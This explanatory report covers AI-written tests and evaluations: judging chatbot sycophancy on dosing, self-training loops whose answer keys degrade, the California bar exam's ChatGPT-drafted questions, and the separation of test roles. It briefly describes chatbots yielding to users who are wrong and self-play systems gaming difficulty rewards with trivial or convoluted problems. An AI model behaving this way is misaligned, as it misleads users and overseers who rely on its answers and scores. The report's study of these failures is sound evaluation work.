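Suppose the health service wants to know how often a chatbot gives way to users who are wrong about a dose. Pharmacists should define failure before anyone gives the task to a model. They might say that the chatbot fails if it drops a correct answer after the user objects without giving new information. They should add cases that don't count as failures, such as when a user supplies a new kidney test result that changes the right dose. Without those cases, the test would reward a chatbot for never changing its answer.

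Next, the service varies who writes the scenarios and which model plays the user. Pharmacists and model A each write 100 scenarios, and models A and B each play the user in all 200. The table shows how many conversations out of 100 an AI judge flags as failures.

| Scenarios written by | Model A plays the user | Model B plays the user |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 4 |
| Pharmacists | 22 | 12 |

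The average is 12%, but a service using only model A's scenarios, with model B as the user, would have reported 4%. It should publish all four figures. If it is comparing two chatbots and the same one does better in all four cells, the ranking is reasonably safe, even though neither chatbot has a single true failure rate. Testers may still have found one chatbot's weak spot and missed the other's, a caution Anthropic gives about its own audits.

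The judge also needs testing, on conversations where people already know whether the chatbot behaved well. To produce known failures, the service can instruct a copy of the chatbot to give way, either in every conversation or in only one in five. The pharmacists should write those instructions separately from the description that the author model receives, to avoid the weakness in Bloom's check. For known good behaviour, they can use conversations in which the chatbot holds firm or rightly changes its answer.

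Say the judge flags 90% of the known failures and 5% of the good conversations. If *f* is the share it flags in the real test, the estimated failure rate is

(*f* − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)

With *f* at 12%, the estimate is 8.2%. False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If the chatbot really fails in only 1% of conversations, this judge flags about 5.9% of them, and about 85% of those flags are wrong. A test for rare behaviour therefore needs plenty of known good cases, including awkward ones.

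Finally, people should label a sample from the test itself, because the known cases may be easier to judge than the real ones. The judge flagged 48 of the 400 conversations. Pharmacists could read all 48 and a random 100 of the other 352, without seeing the judge's scores. If they confirm 30 of the flagged conversations and find no failures among the 100, the failure rate is at least 7.5%. The judge could still have missed about ten failures among the 352, which would raise the rate to about 10%. If two pharmacists disagree about many conversations, the definition of a failure is too vague, and they should rewrite it before anyone uses the score to certify a chatbot.

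## What happens when results shape the next round of training, teaching and tests

Exam boards regularly renew their exams, and developers replace a benchmark once models score close to full marks. If an AI system writes each new set of items, a fault in one round can carry over into the next through models or people.

Suppose the dosing test has few items on judging when the usual dose is wrong. A developer trains a new model on the items its previous model missed, then has the new model write next year's test. The new model has had little practice at this kind of judgement, so its test may include even fewer such items. Pharmacists revise with a chatbot whose practice questions resemble the exam, and teachers drop what the exam leaves out. Scores rise and the exam board treats the higher average as normal, although candidates know less about the neglected topic than before.

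### Models that learn from their own questions

The nearest experiments on models are self-training systems that write their own problems. The problems are exercises rather than a certification test, but the system writes them, sets the key and learns from the results. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with two copies of a small model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. Each round works as follows:

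1. The Solver answers each of the Challenger's problems ten times. The Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, where *p* is the share of answers that match the most common one. The reward peaks when half the answers agree, which pushes the Challenger towards problems the Solver finds hard. Near copies within a batch cost it some of the reward.
2. The Challenger writes 8,000 problems. The software keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, and the most common answer becomes the key.
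3. The Solver trains on these problems and earns a reward whenever its answer matches the key.

Nobody checked the answer keys during training, but the researchers later compared samples of them with answers from GPT-4o and from Gemini. The table shows the results for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Round | Keys correct according to GPT-4o (%) | Keys correct according to Gemini (%) | First-round Solver's score on this round's problems (%) | Average on outside maths benchmarks |
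|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | – | 42.6 |
| 1 | 79 | 71 | 59 | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69 | 56 | 53 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63 | 49 | 47 | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 42 | – | 46.5 |

The problems became harder and the answer keys less accurate, yet scores on outside benchmarks rose for three rounds. Scores fell in the fourth round but stayed about four points above the starting level. Estimates from GPT-4o and Gemini of how many keys were right differ by 8 to 14 points, and models often share mistakes, so the decline in key accuracy is better established than the exact figures.

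Wrong answer keys can't fully explain the fall. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, when 71% of its keys were right, while the 4-billion model was still improving with 49% right. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models also lost variety or amplified their own biases. The loop did worse when a single model played both roles. Its benchmark average peaked after the first round, and by the fourth only 34% of its keys were right.

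### Why the loop's own scores look normal

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) reran R-Zero for five rounds. The benchmark average fell from 49.1 in the third round to 42.9 in the fifth, almost back to its starting level. The share of new problems that repeated an earlier one, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 71% to 84%.

R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares only the wording of problems in the same batch. The penalty fell over the same period, but the Challenger could avoid it by reusing problems from earlier batches, or by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into the same puzzle about cars and wheels. R-Diverse stores earlier problems and translates each new one into a short program to compare how they are solved. With these changes the average reached 52.6 in the fifth round, although GPT-4o still classed 53% of the new problems as repeats.

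The Solver's score on the newest problems is equally uninformative, because the Challenger aims for problems that the Solver gets right about half the time. In R-Diverse, the Solver scored between 47% and 51% on each new set before training on it. Its improvement showed only when it was retested on the first round's problems, where its score rose from 47.5% before training to 60.5% after five rounds.

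### Systems that kept improving

Performance does not always decline after two or three rounds. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) replaced the vote with a judge model and retrained the judge every round. Their system improved through all ten rounds, gaining 9.5 points on tasks with checkable answers and 11.2 on open-ended ones. With a frozen judge, progress stopped after about three rounds, apparently because the judge could no longer tell the Solver's better answers from its worse ones.

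The judge learned from pairs of answers that the researchers ranked by how the system had produced them. They assumed, for instance, that an answer assembled from solutions to smaller tasks would beat one written in a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.8, as an outside judge, preferred the assembled answer in only 21% of first-round comparisons, but in about 70% to 80% later. Pairs that ranked the Solver's answer above the Challenger's were much more reliable at the start. The loop wasn't fully closed, because the judge began as a model that other researchers had already trained to rate answers.

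Training a judge on an earlier judge's verdicts can fail. Chen and colleagues trained an open model on more than 40,000 verdicts from the judge in CLAIM, their system for writing school English items. As they adjusted the training, the share of the original judge's rejections that the new judge caught rose from 8% to 63%. But its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of its own rejections that matched the original judge's, never passed 0.25. So when it caught 63%, at least 84% of the items it rejected were ones the original judge had accepted.

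A small amount of human material seems to help a good deal. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) added 1% or 5% of a set of 232,000 web questions to R-Zero's loop, both as examples for the Challenger and as exercises for the Solver. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 53.7 across mathematics and general benchmarks with R-Zero alone, 55.1 with the 1% sample and 56.7 with the 5% sample. A comparable model trained on the whole set scored 56.0. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the 5% sample closed less than half of the gap between R-Zero alone and training on the whole set.

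The human questions also kept the problems steady in length and variety of wording. Without them, a measure of that variety fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps, then recovered only because the problems had become extremely long. The human questions helped most in their own subject, so a human anchor made up of dose calculations would probably do little to protect items on judgement.

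Two other exceptions are less direct evidence about tests. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a system that writes its own problems about images was still improving after five rounds. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model's own answer keys became more accurate over three rounds, but the model answered existing questions, and no Challenger made them harder.

### What a checkable reward protects

When the reward comes from a model's own votes or confidence, training strengthens whichever answer the model already preferred, according to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer, the wrong answer's share grows to 75%, 86% and then 92%. The model's answers agree more each round,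 while its accuracy falls from 40% to 8%. The same process would have raised accuracy if the majority answer had been right at the start.

He and colleagues found that performance rose and then fell with every reward of this kind that they tried, and that the timing depended mainly on the starting model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. After long training on majority votes, a small model answered 0 to a chemistry problem about a sugar solution and a physics problem about a wheel, even though its working contained the correct answers. It earned the full reward both times because all its attempts agreed.

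Such failures can also spread from one problem to others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) finds that they become more severe as the training set grows, which fits He and colleagues' finding that small sets can avoid collapse. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unclear when a vote can safely replace a real check.

A program that checks answers avoids this problem because its rules don't change as the model does. It still rejects a faulty proof, however confident the model has become. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a 200-round loop using Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. One model wrote simpler versions of theorems that remained unproved, and another tried to prove both the originals and the simpler versions. By the end, their 7-billion-parameter model had proved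 more of the 3,323 target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each.

But Lean only checks whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is worth proving. When the researchers rewarded the problem writer for difficulty alone, more than 80% of its theorems ended up with conclusions of the form "A or B", often long and convoluted. They prevented this by having a frozen copy of the model score each theorem for clarity and relevance to an unproved target. The scoring guide came from people who had read many generated theorems and noted their flaws. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) addresses the same tendency with a mathematical measure of theorem diversity.

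Programming tasks show a similar weakness. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model sets and solves its own coding problems. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, point out that the model tended to set trivial problems, such as writing a function that returns its own input. They argue that a loop that only reworks what a model already knows will eventually run out of useful material, so it needs documents or tasks from outside. A checkable reward therefore keeps the answer key correct but doesn't ensure that the test covers everything it should. In the dosing test, a formula could keep every calculation key right for 200 rounds without adding any of the missing judgement items.

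### The analogy with model collapse

Repeatedly training a model on its own output can degrade it until it no longer reflects the original data, which researchers call model collapse. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) lists mixing real data into each round as one remedy, and adding human-written items when a test is renewed could help in a similar way.

Model collapse is only a loose analogy for this process. In a typical collapse experiment, each model learns to imitate the text of the one before. Exam candidates are not copies of the exam's author, and an exam board chooses among items, corrects their answer keys and can return to a blueprint that no model has altered. Reviewers can slow the decline by removing errors, or speed it up by rejecting unusual items.

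Collapse experiments are also a poor guide to how fast collapse happens. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced a rapid loss of variety to software that reused the same random numbers in every generation. When they stopped reusing the numbers, about 98% of four-word sequences were still distinct after three generations in the two models they compared. Five models still drifted slowly without the reused numbers, and three of them became incoherent while their diversity scores stayed high. An exam board that checked its questions only with a diversity score could miss the same kind of decline.

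### Washback, the effect of a test on teaching

Teachers and students also adapt to tests, an effect that language-testing researchers call washback. In *Does Washback Exist?*, Alderson and Wall (1993) pointed out that people had asserted this effect much more often than they had observed it. They divided the idea into 15 claims that researchers could test separately, including the claims that a test affects what teachers teach and that it affects how they teach.

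A study of a new English exam in Sri Lanka found that the exam changed the content of lessons but had little effect on teaching methods. Alderson and Hamp-Lyons (1996) watched two teachers who each taught both TOEFL preparation and ordinary English classes. The teachers differed at least as much as the two kinds of class did, so a narrow exam will not narrow every teacher's lessons equally.

Washback can also make scores misleading. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied an American school district that had replaced its standardised test. Third-grade mathematics scores fell by about half a school year, then recovered over the next few years as schools became used to the new test. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who did much worse on it than earlier pupils had. Much of the recovery was evidently specific to the new test.

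AI could strengthen this effect. Test-prep companies have always studied past papers, but a chatbot related to the AI that wrote an exam can produce unlimited practice questions with the same style and the same gaps. AI could also weaken the effect, because a teacher can just as easily ask for questions on a topic the exam neglects.

Nobody appears to have measured the full loop for human candidates, from an AI-written exam through AI-aided teaching and practice to the next AI-written exam. Medical students with access to an AI training platform had higher exam scores, as described earlier, but that result covers only one part of the loop. A convincing study would randomly assign candidates to practise with questions written by the model that wrote the exam, by an unrelated model or by people, then give all of them both the exam and a human-written test.

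The exam board can complete the feedback loop without noticing. Suppose 60% of candidates answer the judgement items correctly in the first year. Teachers then spend less time on judgement because it carries few marks, and the figure drops to 45%. If the board routinely discards items that fewer than half the candidates get right, it will remove the judgement items as too hard, and teachers will have even less reason to cover judgement the following year.

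### An illustrative model of renewal

A simple model shows how small losses could build up. Its numbers are invented, because nobody has measured them for a real exam. Let *c* be the share of rarely tested content that the test covers, starting at 100%. At each renewal, the AI author keeps 90% of what the previous test covered. Independent human experts write a share *h* of the new items and restore full coverage in their share. Then

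*c*(next) = 0.9(1 − *h*)*c* + *h*

With no human items, coverage falls to 0.9⁵, or 59%, after five renewals and keeps falling towards zero. With *h* = 0.2, coverage over the same five renewals falls to 92%, 86%, 82%, 79% and 77%, then settles at 71%, where the experts' additions balance the losses. If the AI author keeps a share *k* instead of 90%, the long-run level is *h* / (1 − *k*(1 − *h*)).

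| Kept by the AI author at each renewal | Human share of new items | Coverage after five renewals | Long-run coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 59% | 0% |
| 90% | 20% | 77% | 71% |
| 90% | 50% | 91% | 91% |
| 80% | 20% | 60% | 56% |
| 99% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| 99% | 20% | 97% | 96% |

The result depends heavily on how much rare content the AI author keeps, which is the number a board is least likely to know. It also depends on how much the experts cover. If they covered only 70% themselves, the long-run figure with *h* = 0.2 would be 50% instead of 71%.

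Coverage keeps falling because the AI author works from the previous test. If it worked from the original blueprint every time and still missed 10% of the rare content, coverage would stay at 90% without human items, and at 92% with *h* = 0.2.

The model also spreads the experts' work evenly over the whole test, which a sensible board would not do. If experts write all 20 of the dosing test's judgement items each year, that part of the test stays complete no matter what the AI author leaves out.

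Human items may help more than the formula predicts. With *h* = 0.05, long-run coverage would be only 34%, yet in the experiment by Yu and colleagues a small human sample kept the variety of questions steady, probably in part because it also gave the Challenger examples to follow. But Yu and colleagues measured variety in wording and benchmark scores, not coverage of a blueprint, so their result can't supply a value for *h*.

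### What to monitor

To detect drift, a board needs a measure that the loop doesn't change. The most practical is a fixed set of human anchor items, which it mixes unannounced into every exam and keeps secret. Suppose the dosing test produces these average scores:

| Year | New AI-written items (%) | Human anchor items (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 70 | 2 |
| 2 | 76 | 71 | 5 |
| 3 | 80 | 71 | 9 |

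With 400 candidates a year and a standard deviation of 15 points on each kind of item, the margin of error for a change between two years is about 2 points. The eight-point rise on the new items is therefore real, but the one-point rise on the anchors could be chance. Either the new items have become easier, or candidates have improved at this author's items without improving at dosing.

To tell these apart, the board can give some third-year candidates the AI-written items from year 1, provided those items haven't leaked. If they score about 72%, as the first candidates did, the new items are easier and equating can correct for that. If they score about 80%, candidates have adapted to the AI's items, and the board should compare what they practised with what the blueprint requires.

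The anchor set needs enough judgement items for the board to report them separately, since a rise in calculation scores could hide a fall in judgement scores. It also needs a sealed reserve. If anchor items leak, scores on them will rise and the gap will close even though nobody has improved. Experts should retire anchors when drug guidance changes and link their replacements to the old set before removing it.

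Developers of AI models have to keep the anchors out of both the training data and decisions about training. Chu and colleagues stopped training each system when its benchmark average began to fall, and reported the version from just before the decline. This was a sensible way to avoid damage, but it meant they used the same benchmarks to choose the models and to measure them. A developer who uses one anchor set to decide when to stop training needs a different set to report the result.

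Job outcomes are the most relevant evidence and usually the slowest to arrive. If certified advisers make one serious error in every 1,000 recommendations, a sample of 20,000 would contain about 20 errors, give or take nine, so a 25% rise in the error rate would be hard to detect. The records also leave out candidates who failed and never worked as advisers. For a deployed chatbot, pharmacists can label a random sample of real conversations each month, plus extra samples of the unusual cases that the test tends to leave out.

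The board should decide in advance how large a gap will trigger action, such as five points in two consecutive years. If the gap reaches that threshold, the board would stop basing new tests on the previous one, return to the blueprint and commission human-written items for the parts where anchor scores have stalled or fallen.

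## Separating the author, the checker and the scorer

Checks on a test work only if the people who run them are free to find fault and someone can act on what they find. About 4,200 people took the California bar exam in February 2025 to qualify as lawyers. One firm wrote 29 of the exam's 200 multiple-choice questions with ChatGPT, led the panels that reviewed the questions, and later analysed how the questions had performed.

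### How a testing consultant came to write questions

The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, used to get the multiple-choice questions for its bar exam from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE). In 2024 it decided to offer the exam remotely, mainly to save money, but the NCBE does not allow its questions to be used in remote exams. According to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026), the State Bar did not sign a contract with Kaplan, a test-preparation company, for new questions until August 2024. That left six months for work that can take the NCBE three years.

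The contract named seven subjects but not the topics within them. It also let Kaplan use questions from the State Bar's exam for first-year law students. Those questions did not cover half of the criminal law subject by weight, including the rules on police searches and illegally obtained evidence. Staff noticed in October, when they began working out how many questions each topic needed. With a blueprint in August, they would have seen the gap before anyone wrote a question.

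On 30 October a programme director asked ACS Ventures, the State Bar's consultant on test statistics, to fill the gap. ACS had already used ChatGPT to write 14 questions for a trial in November. According to the State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, ACS edited the new drafts to give them a standard structure but did not check them for accuracy, bias or suitability for new lawyers. Nobody now at the State Bar can identify who decided to use ACS. Staff did not tell the executive director, the governing board or the Committee of Bar Examiners, which oversees the exam.

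| Step | What ACS did | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing content | No recorded part | The State Bar and Kaplan listed the topics; the State Bar set their weights |
| Writing | Wrote 29 questions with ChatGPT | Kaplan wrote 117; the State Bar took 54 from its first-year question bank |
| Reviewing | Designed the process and led the panels | 17 panellists judged the questions; one legal expert edited and checked them |
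| Trying out | Recommended a trial of 49 questions instead of 35, then wrote the extra 14 | Kaplan wrote the other 35 |
| Scoring | Analysed all 200 questions and chose which to leave out | The expert's concerns led ACS to drop four more |
| Setting the pass mark | Recommended 560 | The Committee proposed 534, and the California Supreme Court approved it |

ChatGPT only drafted questions. People reviewed them without knowing their source, and people took the exam, so a firm, rather than a model, held more than one role.

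### How the AI-written questions performed

ACS flagged a question for a performance issue if its difficulty or discrimination was outside a target range, or if candidates largely ignored two or more of its four options. The table combines figures from the California State Auditor and the State Bar of California's *Appendix of Exhibits ISO Petition on February 2025 Bar Exam Scoring*, and adds 95% ranges.

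| | AI-written (ACS) | Kaplan | First-year exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
| With performance issues | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| Range for that percentage | 28–62% | 11–24% | 8–27% |
| With negative discrimination | 6 (21%) | 9 (8%) | 2 (4%) |
| Left out of the scores | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) |
| Scored | 23 | 100 | 48 |
| Scored despite an issue | 7 | 8 | 4 |

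The range for the AI-written questions is wide because there were few of them. But if they had been no worse than the other questions, ACS would have flagged 13 or more of them only about once in a thousand exams.

The count also depends on the cut-offs. The State Bar's stated targets were for 30% to 80% of candidates to answer correctly, for discrimination to be above 0.10, and for at least three options to attract 5% of candidates each. By its published figures, 20 of the 29 AI-written questions missed at least one target, so ACS apparently used looser limits when it flagged 13. The other questions can't be recounted this way because the petition gives individual figures for few of them.

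All six AI-written questions that ACS left out had negative discrimination. On one, about criminal law, 46% of candidates chose option B and 33% chose the keyed answer, D. Those who chose D tended to do worse on the rest of the exam, which suggests a wrong key or a second defensible answer. Yet the legal expert found no possible legal errors in the AI-written questions. The expert did find them in six of the 200 questions, four from Kaplan and two from the first-year exam.

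Leaving the worst questions out of the scoring made the sources look more alike. Average discrimination rose from 0.13 to 0.18 for the AI-written questions, from 0.19 to 0.21 for Kaplan's and from 0.18 to 0.19 for the first-year questions. A board judging how well an author writes questions should therefore look at all the questions the author submitted.

The pass rate rose because the State Bar adjusted the scoring after the exam software crashed and froze and the proctoring went badly. About 36% of candidates would have passed without the adjustments, and 65.3% passed with them. A low pass mark, together with estimated scores for blank answers, added 22 percentage points. Counting the higher of two marks for written answers added 5.4, and replacing low scores on a practical task with essay scores added 1.9. The scored AI-written questions were slightly easier than the others, but this gave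 an average candidate only about one extra mark out of 171.

### Why they did worse

The mix of subjects doesn't explain the gap. If ACS had flagged the AI-written questions at the same rate as the other questions in each subject, it would have flagged about four instead of 13. In criminal law, it flagged 8 of its own 14 questions and 1 of the other 15. Differences between topics within a subject may still matter, because ACS wrote its criminal law questions to cover the parts that the first-year questions had missed.

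A lack of pretesting let weak questions through from every source. The State Bar had tried out only 35 of the 200 questions on candidates, so it had no statistics on the other 165 before the exam. But it had tried out 11 of the AI-written questions (38%), about 21% of Kaplan's and none of the first-year ones, so differences in pretesting rates don't explain why the AI-written questions did worst.

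Trying questions out may still have helped. ACS wrote two questions per subject for the November trial, and the later request was for questions to fill gaps in criminal law and torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). The eight AI-written questions in other subjects therefore almost certainly came from the trial, and ACS flagged only one of them. It flagged 12 of the 21 in criminal law and torts, most of which nobody had tried out. The State Bar had kept only the questions that performed best in the trial, so a lower flag rate among them is roughly what a pretest should achieve, though the difference in subjects may also have contributed.

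The questions also had different amounts of legal editing. Kaplan's lawyers wrote, edited and reviewed theirs before submitting them, and revised them again after the panels' comments. No lawyer was required to check the ChatGPT drafts before the panels saw them. After that, one expert covered all seven subjects, whereas the NCBE uses two independent experts for each. The panels had raised concerns about 17 of the 29 questions that ACS later left out. The expert saw 25 of the 29 and initially approved them all, after making his own edits. However, his main task was to check the law and the wording, not to predict how candidates would respond.

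Haste contributed to all of this, and the data can't separate its effects from those of AI drafting. The comparison is between quickly produced AI drafts with little legal editing and questions that lawyers had worked on for longer. It is fairly strong evidence against using such drafts in a licensing exam, but much weaker evidence that AI can't help to write good questions, since AI-written items discriminated about as well as others in the college and internal-audit exams discussed earlier. The California State Auditor likewise did not consider the use of AI "inherently problematic", but criticised the lack of a structured process and of communication with the State Bar's leaders.

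### The dispute over ACS's role

Critics objected to ACS's dual role as much as to the use of AI. Basick and Moran (2025), in *California bar exam plunges to new low amid scandal*, called it a "blatant conflict of interest" for a firm to write questions and then validate them. Martin Pritikin, a law school dean, said in the ABA Journal's *Some of California's troubled bar exam was drafted by nonlawyers* that ACS had an obvious incentive to assess favourably an exam it had helped to write. Kaplan, by contrast, had to give up its bar-preparation business in California to avoid a conflict.

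Fortune reported that the State Bar's executive director expressed confidence in the questions. The State Bar told the court that the 171 scored questions had a reliability of 0.89, above its target of 0.80. According to the legal news site Above the Law, the bar examiners responded to the accusation of a conflict of interest by stressing that the statistical process isn't subjective.

The removals partly support that reply. ACS left out all 17 questions with negative discrimination, including six of its own. It then chose eight more to leave out, none of them its own. One of the eight was a first-year criminal law question with a discrimination of 0.04, while an AI-written criminal law question at 0.03 stayed in. This isn't evidence of favouritism, because eight questions picked at random from those remaining would have included no AI-written ones about a third of the time, and ACS had to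 preserve coverage of each subject. But choosing the eight involved judgement, and so did setting the cut-offs for flagging a question.

High overall reliability doesn't rule out poor questions on one topic. The California State Auditor found that ACS's several roles created the appearance of influence and increased the risk of perceived conflicts, but it did not conclude that ACS had favoured its own work. The State Bar accepted the finding. In May 2025 the California Supreme Court approved the scoring but said it remained concerned about how the questions had been written, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025). The court also ordered a return to the NCBE's questions for the July exam.

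### Which roles can go together

An exam board has two reasons to separate the author, checker and scorer. A firm may be reluctant to find fault with its own work, and a model may fail to detect its own mistakes. Dividing the work between firms addresses the first problem but not necessarily the second, because both firms might use ChatGPT.

The rules in the table would suit the dosing test, whether the candidates are pharmacists or chatbots, and they go further than any of the standards and laws described below.

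| Role | Keep separate from | What to disclose | Who can stop what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the blueprint | Writing, if a model does it; a firm may do both if the exam board approves the blueprint first | The weights and who set them | The board can hold back all writing until it approves |
| Writing and keying | Reviewing, analysing and taking the test | Each author model and its share of the items; the source of the keys | The author can withdraw an item |
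| Reviewing | Writing; a related model may flag faults but not approve items | How the board chose the experts and whether they knew the source | Any expert can block an item until the board resolves the objection |
| Analysing results | Writing | Cut-offs fixed in advance; results for every item, by author | The analyst can keep an item out of the scores |
| Advising on the pass mark | Writing; the analyst may do it | The method, the advice and the final mark | The board can delay the results |
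| Taking the test, if a chatbot | Every other role, for the chatbot and related models | Any known relationship to the author, reviewer or judge | The board can withhold the certificate |
| Approving release | Writing, and any contract that pays for meeting the exam date | Objections still open | A named official can postpone the exam |

A small certifying body may not be able to afford so many separate contractors. It could let one firm write and analyse the items if the firm commits to its cut-offs beforehand and an outside statistician repeats the calculations. It shouldn't save money by having the model that wrote the items also approve them, since a second opinion from one pharmacist costs little by comparison.

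Separating these roles can also keep information from the people who need it. ACS had already chosen 175 questions to score when the State Bar told it about the expert's legal concerns. Reviewers should work independently, but the analyst needs their objections before deciding which questions to score.

The power to stop a test's release is of little use without another test to give. The State Bar had until 1 November 2024 to order the NCBE's questions for February, but its trial took place on 8 and 9 November. Twelve days before the exam, it asked the expert to review all 200 questions. He found that 60 needed minor corrections, in addition to the six with possible legal errors. The State Bar changed none of them, because it had already printed the materials and loaded the questions into the exam software. A board should schedule its trial and final review while it can still order other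 questions, or keep an older form of the test in reserve.

### What professional standards and California law require

When validation relies on expert judgement, the testing *Standards* call for a record of how the experts were chosen and what their qualifications are. The State Bar recorded neither for its 17 panellists, whom staff found partly through personal contacts. An exam could meet these expectations, and pass the independent sorting of items described earlier, even if one firm both wrote the items and analysed the results.

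Guidance on AI-written test items, such as that of the National Commission for Certifying Agencies, mostly fits AI into existing procedures. The physical therapy boards' suggestion that models write only the wrong options comes closer to separating the roles, because the model doesn't set the correct answer. But the same firm could still judge the finished item.

To address that gap, the California State Auditor recommends that the State Bar, if it develops its own exam, have controls by December 2026 that separate contractors' responsibilities at different stages, with independent review and approval. One contractor may still have several roles, but the State Bar should then supervise it formally. The recommendation applies only to contractors, so two of them could use the same model and still comply.

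The State Bar agreed with all the recommendations, though it disputed some of the findings. It had already adopted rules for choosing panellists and planned to recruit three experts for each subject. Since November 2025 its policy has required the governing board to approve any use of AI to draft bar exam questions. Had that policy been in force earlier, the board would have had a chance to refuse ACS's drafts.

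California has also passed two laws on the subject. The first (GovBuddy, *SB 253*, 2025) requires the Committee of Bar Examiners to give 18 months' notice before it changes the supplier or creator of the multiple-choice questions. That would probably have ruled out a request to ACS four months before the exam. The Committee must also give notice if it uses AI to create questions or grade answers.

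The second law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1651* (2026), takes effect in January 2028. The State Bar will have to post a disclosure of AI-generated exam content on its website 60 days before the exam, even if a person has revised the content. The rule covers answer keys and scoring rubrics as well as questions, and a similar one covers study materials. For the February 2025 exam, the disclosure would have been due in late December, about two weeks before the State Bar finalised the questions.

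Neither law requires the State Bar to name the model or to keep its author and reviewer apart. The second law covers only content that the State Bar develops or explicitly orders. Legislators added that limit after the State Bar objected that it wouldn't know whether outside suppliers had used AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1651 (Dixon)* (2026). But California will switch to a new NCBE exam in July 2028, according to the California Courts' *California Supreme Court Approves Adoption of NextGen Uniform Bar Exam* (2026). The disclosure rule will probably not cover most of the questions that future lawyers answer, unless the State Bar obtains the information by contract. The State Bar limited AI use in its contract with Kaplan but not in its contract with ACS.

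### Independent auditors of AI models

AI developers face the same problem when they use their own models to write and judge safety tests. Moving a testing tool to an outside body, as Anthropic did with Petri, takes control of the tool away from the developer. But the move doesn't determine which model writes the scenarios or scores the answers each time someone uses it.

Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). Financial independence would remove an auditor's incentive to please the developer, but it wouldn't make the evidence independent. Suppose an auditor with no ties to a developer checks a safety report by rerunning the developer's tests. If the developer's model wrote those tests and left out a kind of failure,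 the auditor will reproduce the results and miss the same failure.

An auditor can guard against this by recording which model or person wrote each test, set its answer key and judged the answers, and how each is related to the model under audit. For the most serious risks, the auditor should also commission some tests from people who haven't seen the developer's tests. The contract should let the auditor publish the results of those new tests even if the developer objects. Otherwise the auditor would be like the bar exam's legal expert, who found problems but could not stop the exam.
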